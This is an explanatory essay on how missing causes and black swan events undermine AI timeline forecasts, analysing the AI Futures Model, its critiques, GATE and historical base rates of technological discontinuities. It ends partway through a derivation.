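# Black swan risk in AI forecasting: how to forecast when important causes may be missing

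## What a black swan is, and what it means for a forecast of AI

AI forecasting means estimating how fast artificial intelligence will progress and what effects it will have. Forecasters estimate dates, such as the year in which AI systems will take over the work of software engineers, and quantities, such as the computing power that the largest training run will use in 2030. They reason from drivers, which are causes that affect the outcome being forecast. Most AI forecasts rest on a short list of drivers: computing power, algorithms, data, money and government rules. Some forecasters weigh these by judgement. Others build a structural forecast, which computes the answer from an explicit list of drivers and the relations between them.

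No such list is complete. An unmodelled pressure is a driver that can change the outcome but is not represented in the forecast. Forecasters know about many unmodelled pressures and leave them out for convenience or for lack of data. There are others that nobody has thought of, and black swans usually come from these. A black swan is an event that the forecaster did not foresee, that has large effects, and that looks explainable afterwards.

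### Black swans and grey swans

Europeans believed that all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. In the prologue to *The Black Swan* (second edition 2010), the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb used the term "black swan" for events with three attributes. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the war of 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet. He also counts cases where something that everyone expected fails to happen. If nearly all forecasters expected automated programmers by 2030 and none had appeared by 2040, that too would be a black swan.

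Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knew. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them, and Taleb calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe mistake that readers make with his idea. This matters in AI because much of the relevant knowledge is private. The release of a new training method will not surprise engineers who have watched it work for six months, but a forecaster outside the company may have to start their forecast again.

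In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, the economists Barth and Schreft (2025) try to define a black swan without reference to the observer. They object that rarity and unpredictability are incompatible, because calling a storm a once-in-a-century event requires a probability distribution for storms. They therefore define a black swan as an "unknown unknown", an event outside human experience that shows the accepted model of cause and effect was wrong. In their scheme, a grey swan is an event that people know can happen but whose probability they cannot state. Analysts can keep their models after a grey swan and adjust the parameters, but they have to rebuild the models after a black swan.

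Their objection to rarity is sound, but the words "accepted model" still make the definition depend on the observer. For example, Barth and Schreft cite writers who called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan and others who called it grey, while Taleb called it white, meaning an event that was certain to come at some point. Barth and Schreft class it as black because it transformed the common view of what was possible, even if a few people had contemplated it. The relative definition is more useful for judging a forecast, since the question is what that forecaster's list contained on the day of the forecast.

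For forecasting, a useful definition of a grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people know is possible but leave out of their plans or give little weight. GARP's *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from an association of risk managers, lists several disasters that fit: Hurricane Katrina, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Fukushima accident and COVID-19 all followed warnings that people largely ignored. A possible example in AI comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, how companies might sharply cut their spending on larger models if revenue disappoints. A forecaster who extends the recent growth of computing power in a straight line has probably heard of this possibility and given it almost no weight. The forecaster can correct that mistake by taking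 an existing warning more seriously, which isn't possible with a black swan because there is no warning to reconsider.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight wrote about the difficulty of assigning probabilities to such events long before they were called black swans. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any group.

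*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst. A nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials. Fire insurance works the same way, because an insurer with enough buildings does not need to know which ones will burn. But AI development has happened only once, so there is no group of comparable histories in which to count how often machines learned to do research by 2030. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

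Knight observed that a person facing a single decision expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then treats it like any other probability. He did not conclude that people should refuse to give such numbers. A forecaster who gives an AI milestone a 30% chance is doing what Knight described. The figure expresses a degree of confidence and is not based on a count of past cases.

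Nearly all of this concerns outcomes that someone has already thought of. Barth and Schreft note that Knight never states whether people under uncertainty know the full set of possible events, though he implies that they do. But Knight ends a list of factors that make for uncertainty with occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Black swans are occurrences of this kind, and forecasters cannot account for them by estimating more carefully the odds of events they have already thought of.

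### What a probabilistic forecast looks like

A usable forecast begins with a milestone defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether it has happened. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster then assigns probabilities to the dates when the milestone might be reached. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to have been reached. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

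A median doesn't show how spread out a forecast is, so forecasters add percentiles. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10th percentile of early 2027, a median of mid 2028 and a 90th percentile of 2038. That means one chance in ten that the milestone comes before early 2027, and one in ten that it comes after 2038 or never. The 90th percentile is much further from the median than the 10th is, as is often the case in AI forecasts. Part of the reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, is that growth in computing power and human labour is projected to slow, so the probability that falls outside the near years is spread over many later ones.

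The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% prediction interval, which should have an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If someone gives such intervals for a new model's scores on ten tests, about eight of the scores should fall inside them. If only four do, the intervals were probably too narrow.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen will happen. A forecaster who gave the same probabilities and saw only nine happen was overconfident. Measuring calibration partly solves Knight's problem. Knight wrote that even where each situation is unique, one can group a single person's decisions and find some regularity in them.

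Automated Coder will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can check the calibration of that forecast by itself. We can only check the forecaster's record on other questions, and that record comes mostly from periods in which no unlisted cause intervened. A forecaster can score well over several quiet years with intervals that are far too narrow for the year in which something new happens. Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock disagree about how much a good score is worth where extreme events matter.

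### Known but held fixed, known but not quantified, not thought of

Uncertainty about the size of a listed driver is different from an omission. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold a year, meaning that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by that factor. Over four years, the low figure compounds to a 16-fold improvement and the high figure to a 1,296-fold one. That gap is enormous, but a forecaster can include it in the calculation. Omissions are harmful because they add nothing to the calculated spread. They come in three kinds.

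Forecasters may know about a driver but hold it fixed. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would then rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast fixes one driver by "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three of the forecasters had not overlooked the possibility of government action. That August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had mentioned their own article on domestic regulation.

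This method is legitimate, and it misleads only readers who forget the condition. As an invented example, suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%. A forecaster can therefore call arrival in 2027 likely if there is no slowdown, and slightly less likely than not overall, without changing their view of the technology.

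A cause may be known but not quantified, and the leading example is AI systems that speed up AI research. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed this feedback among the main gaps in the evidence. They cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

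A trend line that leaves out this driver can be badly wrong. The same review cites a 2025 study that found AI agents completed software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% reliability, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would reach about 58 hours, or seven working days, after four years. If help from AI halved the doubling time throughout, it would reach some 6,700 hours, or more than three working years. Lifland and colleagues report that by November the evaluation group METR had roughly estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

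Finally, the forecaster may not have thought of a driver at all. Forecasters can identify such drivers in their own forecasts only in hindsight, because a driver they can name now is one they know but have yet to quantify. One plausible example is inference-time scaling, which lets a trained model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier progress had depended mostly on more computing power for training and on larger datasets, so a forecaster who listed only those drivers would have left out gains made after training. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that systems using the technique became mainstream between January 2025 and early 2026.

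Even this example needs care, because in hindsight it is easy to claim that the cause was already on the forecast's list. A heading such as "algorithmic progress" could cover almost any invention. A stricter test is whether the old forecast contained any quantity that would have risen when models began to use more computing power per answer. The researchers who developed the technique would have passed this test, which fits Taleb's point that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer.

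Not every bad forecast comes from a missing cause. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd named four drivers of AI progress that he expected to continue through 2028, including the computing power models use when answering. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all four had held up so far, but that his figures for the end of 2026 were still too low. He had underestimated how much progress the drivers on his list would produce.

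### How far the paths to 2030 diverge

Omissions matter more when the plausible futures differ widely, as they do for AI. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development developed, and judge all of them plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls soon after 2025, and AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still need detailed prompting and review. In the second, progress slows but still produces useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI systems become expert collaborators that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. In the fastest, they match or surpass people across cognitive work and revise their own strategic goals as circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues find "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely.

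Events since February fit the faster paths better. Progress did not plateau in 2026, and Todd, who compared forecasts with 18 months of results, found that superforecasters, the general public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts had all underestimated progress. An immediate stall is therefore a poor description of the present. A later stall remains possible, and the OECD's list includes its potential causes, such as a fall in investment or diminishing returns from larger training runs.

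Bengio and colleagues describe four pathways, which depend on technical limits, inputs, investment and algorithmic breakthroughs. None of them includes a war or a deliberate pause, either of which could halt AI development in 2028 even if every listed driver still favoured further progress. The outcome would resemble the stalled scenario, but for a reason that the scenario gave no weight. An unmodelled cause can therefore make a familiar outcome much more likely than the forecast implies, as well as produce one that nobody has described.

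## Stating which causes a forecast includes and which it leaves out

Structural forecasts make it fairly easy to see which causes they include and which they leave out. The forecaster writes an equation for each relation between the drivers and estimates a value for every quantity in the equations. A computer then calculates when the outcome will occur. Anyone can read the equations and check whether they include a given cause.

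The *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025, is one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind. It predicts how far AI systems will automate AI software research and how much that will speed up the research. Some of its parameter values come from data, and the authors call the rest intuitive guesses.

### The loop at the centre of the model

The model tracks the capability of AI systems through effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the study rounds down to ten.

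The three factors don't grow independently. Better AI systems do more of the research, the research makes the software more efficient, and more efficient software yields better AI systems. The full model describes this loop with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reduces it to eight. The main equation gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

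dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human labour if AI systems can do half of all tasks, and ten times as much if they can do 90%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power speed up research, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, once software has become 100 times more efficient, improving it at the same percentage rate takes ten times the research effort. A second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so better software leads to more automation, which in turn speeds up software research.

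### Where METR's trend comes in

The AI Futures Model's equations need to be tied to something measurable, and in December 2025 that was METR's trend in task length. METR records how long human experts take to complete software tasks, then estimates each AI model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. For example, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a human software engineer about five hours. The AI Futures Model uses a stricter success rate of 80%.

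The simplest way to forecast when Automated Coder will arrive is to decide what time horizon it would have and extend the trend to that point. The model adjusts this extrapolation in three ways. Growth in computing power and staff may slow as companies meet limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment, which would slow the trend. Help from AI speeds up research and so makes the horizon grow faster. The authors also expect each doubling of the horizon to take less progress than the one before, which they call superexponential growth. They expect this because an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches.

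The model therefore uses METR's trend only to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The loop determines when a company reaches that amount. The required horizon is a guess. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by a little over six months.

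### Three stages and many runs

The forecast has three stages, but the same equations apply throughout. In the first stage, which ends with Automated Coder, AI systems take over coding. Researchers can then write and run experiments much faster, but they still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

The second stage covers that skill, called research taste, which means setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long it lasts depends on how good the AI systems' research taste is when coding becomes fully automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work.

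In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. Progress then accelerates only if the systems get better at finding new ideas faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the authors' median values, the systems improve slightly too slowly, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. The outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a slowdown that lasts until companies add more computing power.

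These percentages come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The authors give each uncertain parameter a range of values. In each run, the computer draws a new value from every range and uses the model's equations to calculate when each milestone arrives. If Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2030 in half of the runs, the model's probability for that outcome is 50%. With Eli Lifland's ranges, the median date was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. Lifland then adjusted both by judgement.

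### What the simulation measures

The forecast makes no allowance for missing causes, even though its 90th percentile is as late as 2062. All of the spread comes from the ranges that the authors gave to the parameters, and the simulation calculates the probability of each date on the assumption that the equations are right and complete.

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away, and the doubling time is equally likely to be anything from four to eight months. A simulation using only these assumptions puts arrival between 40 and 80 months from now, with no chance of a later arrival. More runs would not change that, because the simulation leaves out causes of delay such as a chip embargo. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an embargo that would delay arrival by 24 months. Under an embargo, arrival falls between 64 and 104 months from now, and 60% of that range lies beyond month 80. The chance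 of arrival after month 80 is therefore 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%.

The group's revisions show that the effect can be large. In April 2025 it had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, along with a timelines model. With median inputs and superexponential growth, that model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031, about five years later. About one year of the difference comes from new parameter values, mostly for the time horizon trend, and another from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The other three years come from changes to the model's structure. About two of them reflect a smaller boost from AI before the milestone, because the old equations had ignored diminishing returns to research and the code contained a bug. The third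 comes from adding the computing power that experiments require. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so none of its runs could include research slowing down because of a chip shortage.

### Auditing the drivers

A forecaster can look for such gaps by listing the drivers that might matter and noting how the forecast treats each one. The table does this for the December 2025 model. It marks a driver "absent" if the authors neither discuss it nor give it a term in the equations.

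| Driver | Status | Treatment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training and experiments | Modelled | The authors project its growth in advance, with a slowdown |
| Human researchers and engineers | Modelled | The authors project their number in advance |
| Help from AI with coding and research | Modelled | It feeds back into the speed of research |
| Ideas becoming harder to find | Modelled | A parameter sets the rate |
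| Training data | Held fixed | Progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms |
| Political response | Held fixed | Since August 2026 the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown |
| Automation of chip design and production | Known but not quantified | It has no term |
| Growth of the wider economy through AI | Known but not quantified | It has no effect on investment in computing power |
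| New training paradigms | Known but not quantified | They have no separate chance of changing the trend |
| War | Absent | It has no term and no stated assumption |

Some of these entries hide a further omission. Computing power counts as modelled, but its path is an input, so a boom in AI revenue inside a simulation does not lead to more chips. A war that cut off the supply of chips would affect the forecast only if someone changed that path by hand.

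In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had not settled whether they were predicting real dates or dates in a world without government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them were explicitly assuming that there would be none. A forecaster who combined these numbers with a separate estimate of regulation might have counted regulation twice or left it out, and could not have told which. Lifland and colleagues then decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition can be read as excluding war too, in which case the forecast gives no date for a world at war.

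Comparing a forecast with someone else's list of possible causes can show what the forecast leaves out. Genewein and colleagues name seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence, and call their list non-exhaustive. The AI Futures Model directly represents one of them, the growing difficulty of research. Its assumptions cover three others, which are a shortage of data, the rising cost of chips and energy, and deliberate slowdown. The model has no separate quantity for the remaining three: large neural networks may not be enough to reach human-level AI, systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones, and self-improvement may stall because researchers have no reliable way to judge work better than their own. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, raised a related worry that problems with AI systems' reasoning and alignment could slow automation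 even as their technical skill grows.

War is not among the seven either, though Genewein and colleagues mention military misuse as a possible reason for a slowdown. Two lists written by people in the same field will probably leave out some of the same causes.

### How the shape of a curve can fix the answer

A forecast could include every relevant cause and still be wrong about how they connect. In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model on these grounds. The main target was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The curve had a weight of 45% in the model.

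If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months. When d is below 1, this total approaches t / (1 − d) as n grows, so the horizon becomes infinite after that many months. With the forecasting model's median doubling time of 4.5 months and d at 0.9, that takes 45 months. The current horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could only manage tasks of a few nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. To titotal, this suggested that the choice of curve, not the data, was producing the early dates.

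*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that a forecaster who lowers the current horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI systems already are. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the date of the singularity still depends on t and d, and the evidence for d is thin. When Lifland compared the difficulty of tasks of different lengths by intuition, the jump from hours to weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and the jump from weeks to years about 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, these values put the infinite horizon 64 and 15 months away, respectively.

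The authors defended superexponential growth with two theoretical arguments. The first is the argument from infinite horizons. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing one's own mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does. They conceded that the recent speed-up in METR's data was not strong evidence, and agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the past data.

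The two invented curves in this table show how little we can conclude from past data. The time horizon doubles every six months on the first curve, while each doubling on the second takes 10% less time than the last.

| Months from now | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | 3.75 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| −12 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
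| 24 | 16 hours | 132 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 25,600 hours |

The two curves differ by at most about 13% over the past two years, but three years from now one gives a horizon of eight working days and the other nearly 13 working years. No benchmark of the present kind could have been used to distinguish them in advance. Cotra reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. Longer tasks are more expensive to build and time, so measurement is becoming harder just as the curves start to separate.

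Titotal also found that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards. The authors traced much of the poor fit to the bug in their code for how fast AI speeds up research. Fixing it moved the median date by about nine months. After they dealt with all the problems that titotal and another critic found, the median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

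The two sides disagree most about what to do with a model this uncertain. Titotal wants strong conceptual support or a good match with data before anyone bases decisions on a model, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is relying on a guess about what AI will do to legal careers, even if they never write down a number. This is a good reason to build such models, and 30% is still a serious probability, but neither point adds support for the simulated dates. The superexponential curve was an opinion about how AI develops, and a reader who rejected it could have changed the forecast by years without disputing any measurement.

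The new model is also sensitive to the assumed form of growth. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moved the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Kwa found that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### Other ways to build the forecast

One way to reduce this dependence is to use a different measurement. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives to time horizon: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, giving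 a date around May 2028. The curve still matters, but much less than for time horizon, because the target is only a few doublings away.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo roughly the same date for Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence against a mistake in any single measurement, but it is not evidence about the causes missing from the table above, because all three methods feed into the same model with the same projected computing power. An embargo, for example, would delay all three dates.

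Kwa's eight-parameter model is a more direct test of the structure. It drops time horizon and research taste, and it rules out full automation and superexponential growth. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research still falls in 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. Kwa defines a wall as a slowdown in the growth of computing power and labour around 2030, with no new architecture appearing and companies finding nothing else worth scaling up. Neither model estimates the probability of a wall or of government intervention.

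Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, starts from the economy instead. Its *Announcing GATE* introduced an interactive model that applies a theory of economic growth to AI development. In the accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), research improves hardware and software, and AI systems take over tasks and raise output. The growing economy can then pay for more computing power. The model also makes rapid expansion costly, to reflect limits on how quickly companies can build factories and data centres.

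GATE therefore includes two drivers that the AI Futures Model leaves out, hardware research and the money that flows back into AI from the wider economy. It also estimates the computing power required for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, so its forecast does not depend on METR's trend. With its median parameters, it predicts human-level AI in 2034. But it does not separate coding from research taste, and according to the AI Futures Project, GATE does not claim to describe well what happens once AI research is fully automated. Users can change the returns to research, the cost of rapid expansion, the limits of hardware and the difficulty of full automation. These are all economic or technical quantities, so a user who wants to include a blockade or a ban would have to imitate it by making expansion more expensive.

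A forecaster can run both models to see how much an omitted cause matters. If better hardware research brings the date forward a lot in GATE, its absence from the AI Futures Model is a serious gap. If it changes the date little, the simpler treatment is probably good enough. A forecaster can't make this comparison for a cause that both models omit.

### What structural forecasts are good for

Structural forecasts work best when the inputs change steadily. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and that hardware has become cheaper at a fairly constant rate for six decades. A model can combine such trends more reliably than a person can in their head. It can also include known limits, such as the number of chips that factories can make, and be used to calculate when they will start to matter.

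It also forces the forecaster to be consistent. Someone who raises their estimate of growth in computing power must accept an earlier date or explain which other quantity changed. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which influenced both GATE and the AI Futures Model, originally predicted human-level AI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated inputs the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The first forecast was probably far too late, but anyone could see which inputs caused the error and replace them.

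Checking the structure is much harder. Kwa wanted to test the simple model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI did little to automate AI research before 2025. There is therefore almost no historical data on the feedback loop that drives the forecasts. Forecasters can also bias the result unintentionally. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the output while choosing their parameters in August, but acknowledged that they might still have been biased towards the views they already held.

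A model also leaves out any cause that its developers have not thought of. AI systems benefit from a better algorithm only after a company has spent time training a new model with it, but until August 2026 the AI Futures Model assumed that they benefit as soon as someone finds the algorithm. Adding the training step made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, and Lifland and colleagues warned that there might be similar omissions they had not noticed.

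## Estimating how often breakthroughs break a trend

The AI Futures Model doesn't include a separate probability that a new training paradigm will change the trend. A forecaster who wants to add one can start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for such a rate for technological breakthroughs in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to approach human abilities gradually or in a leap.

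### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2019) converted jumps into years of earlier progress so that it could compare a jump in the size of ships with one in the power of explosives. Suppose a record has risen by 2 units a year and an invention raises it by 60 units at once. At the old rate, that would have taken 30 years. If the previous record was set four years earlier, the old trend would have supplied 8 of those units anyway, so AI Impacts subtracts those four years and counts a jump of 26 years. A technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend in one step counts as a jump of zero years.

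The same method works for exponential trends. If a record doubles every ten years and then grows eightfold in one step, that step equals three doublings, or 30 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a century or more large. They also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through a few scattered points. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 contained at least one jump and 15 contained a large one. They found 88 jumps, caused by 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and clear.

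### What caused the ten largest clear jumps

The researcher Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events.

| Event | Jump in years | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | More than 1,000 | The tallest structure went from about 13 to 62.5 metres |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | About 2,100 | A short message took hours instead of more than a week |
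| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | About 1,300 | Messages became faster again, and the service lasted |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | About 230 | Shells rose 25 miles, against a known record of about one |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About 350 | The crossing was four times as fast as the best liner's |
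| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | More than 100 | Its main span was far longer than any before it |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | Power per weight rose from about 2 times that of TNT to 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Moscow to New York took 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | 140 | The record temperature passed 90 kelvin |

Thresholds explain two of these. Aircraft could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time aircraft had the range, their speed had been improving for 16 years, and the first crossing added all of that improvement to the record at once. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000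 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to cross was certain to break the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

AI systems face thresholds too. For example, an AI agent might have to complete 100 steps without an error. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes fewer than 1% of its tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A customer would see a useless product become useful while accuracy per step improved steadily.

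Other jumps happened because someone paid for something that had probably been feasible for some time. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the steamship *Great Eastern* for a trade with the Far East that never needed it. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades. The German army accepted the Paris Gun's poor accuracy and small payload because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the Atlantic cable depended heavily on the persistence and money of one businessman, Cyrus Field.

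Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed directly from a surprise in basic science. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related material did so above 90 kelvin. The bomb also required a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. A forecaster who looks only for scientific discoveries would miss most of the causes in the table.

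### How the choice of cases inflates the rate

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained a large, clear jump, but this doesn't show that a third of all technologies have one, because AI Impacts was looking for abrupt progress. It had collected about ninety suggestions by asking people for examples, offering a bounty for them and searching the web for steep graphs.

Large jumps are memorable, so a sample of technologies that people suggest can greatly overstate how common jumps are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 1,000 technologies have had a large jump, and people suggest 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950. Half of the suggested technologies have had a jump, although the true share is 5%. Because of this bias, AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

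Other errors make the count of jumps too low. The researchers examined certain trends for only part of their history, and they excluded jumps they couldn't clearly distinguish from bad data. The printing press is missing from the table for this reason, although the doubling time of book production fell from 104 to 43 years soon after the press was invented.

The number of jumps also depends on the quantity measured and the curve expected. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other quantities had 0.7. The tonnage of British warships had eleven jumps relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. As with the AI 2027 timelines model, the result depends partly on the choice of curve, and the data do not determine which curve is right.

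### Sempere's count of 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that other people had made for another purpose. Sempere read about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged whether each one's progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve technologies, or 24% of the list, had discontinuities that Sempere called big.

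These judgements were looser than AI Impacts' measurements. Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test, which leaves four technologies, or 8%. A member of AI Impacts provided a partial check. The group had studied eight of the same technologies, including seven that Sempere had rated as plausibly big, and had found large, clear jumps in three. Applying three in seven to Sempere's 12 gives about five, or 10%.

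The same person objected that the categories differ in breadth. "Robotics" covers many technologies, so it may contain a jump even if jumps are rare in each. The base rate for AI therefore depends on whether it is treated as one broad category or many narrow ones, and the counts don't show which choice is right. Sempere also conceded that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. A history of technology mostly lists inventions that mattered, so the selection problem remains, though it is smaller here.

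Another critic rejected the whole exercise, arguing that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can make almost any development look continuous. The critic thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. European ships may have improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the count did not smooth over changes in this way, and that it included radar, for example, despite its many intermediate versions. The criticism still applies to AI Impacts' strict measurements, which would not record a three-year change as a jump even if it left a government unprepared.

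### From a yearly rate to a probability

A share such as 10% has no time limit, and a forecast for 2030 needs one. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, or one in a thousand years. If jumps arrive independently and at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

This follows from dividing the T years into n short periods. The chance of no jump in one period is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance of no jump in any of them is about (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rT) as n grows. Subtracting exp(−rT) from 1 gives the chance of at least one jump.

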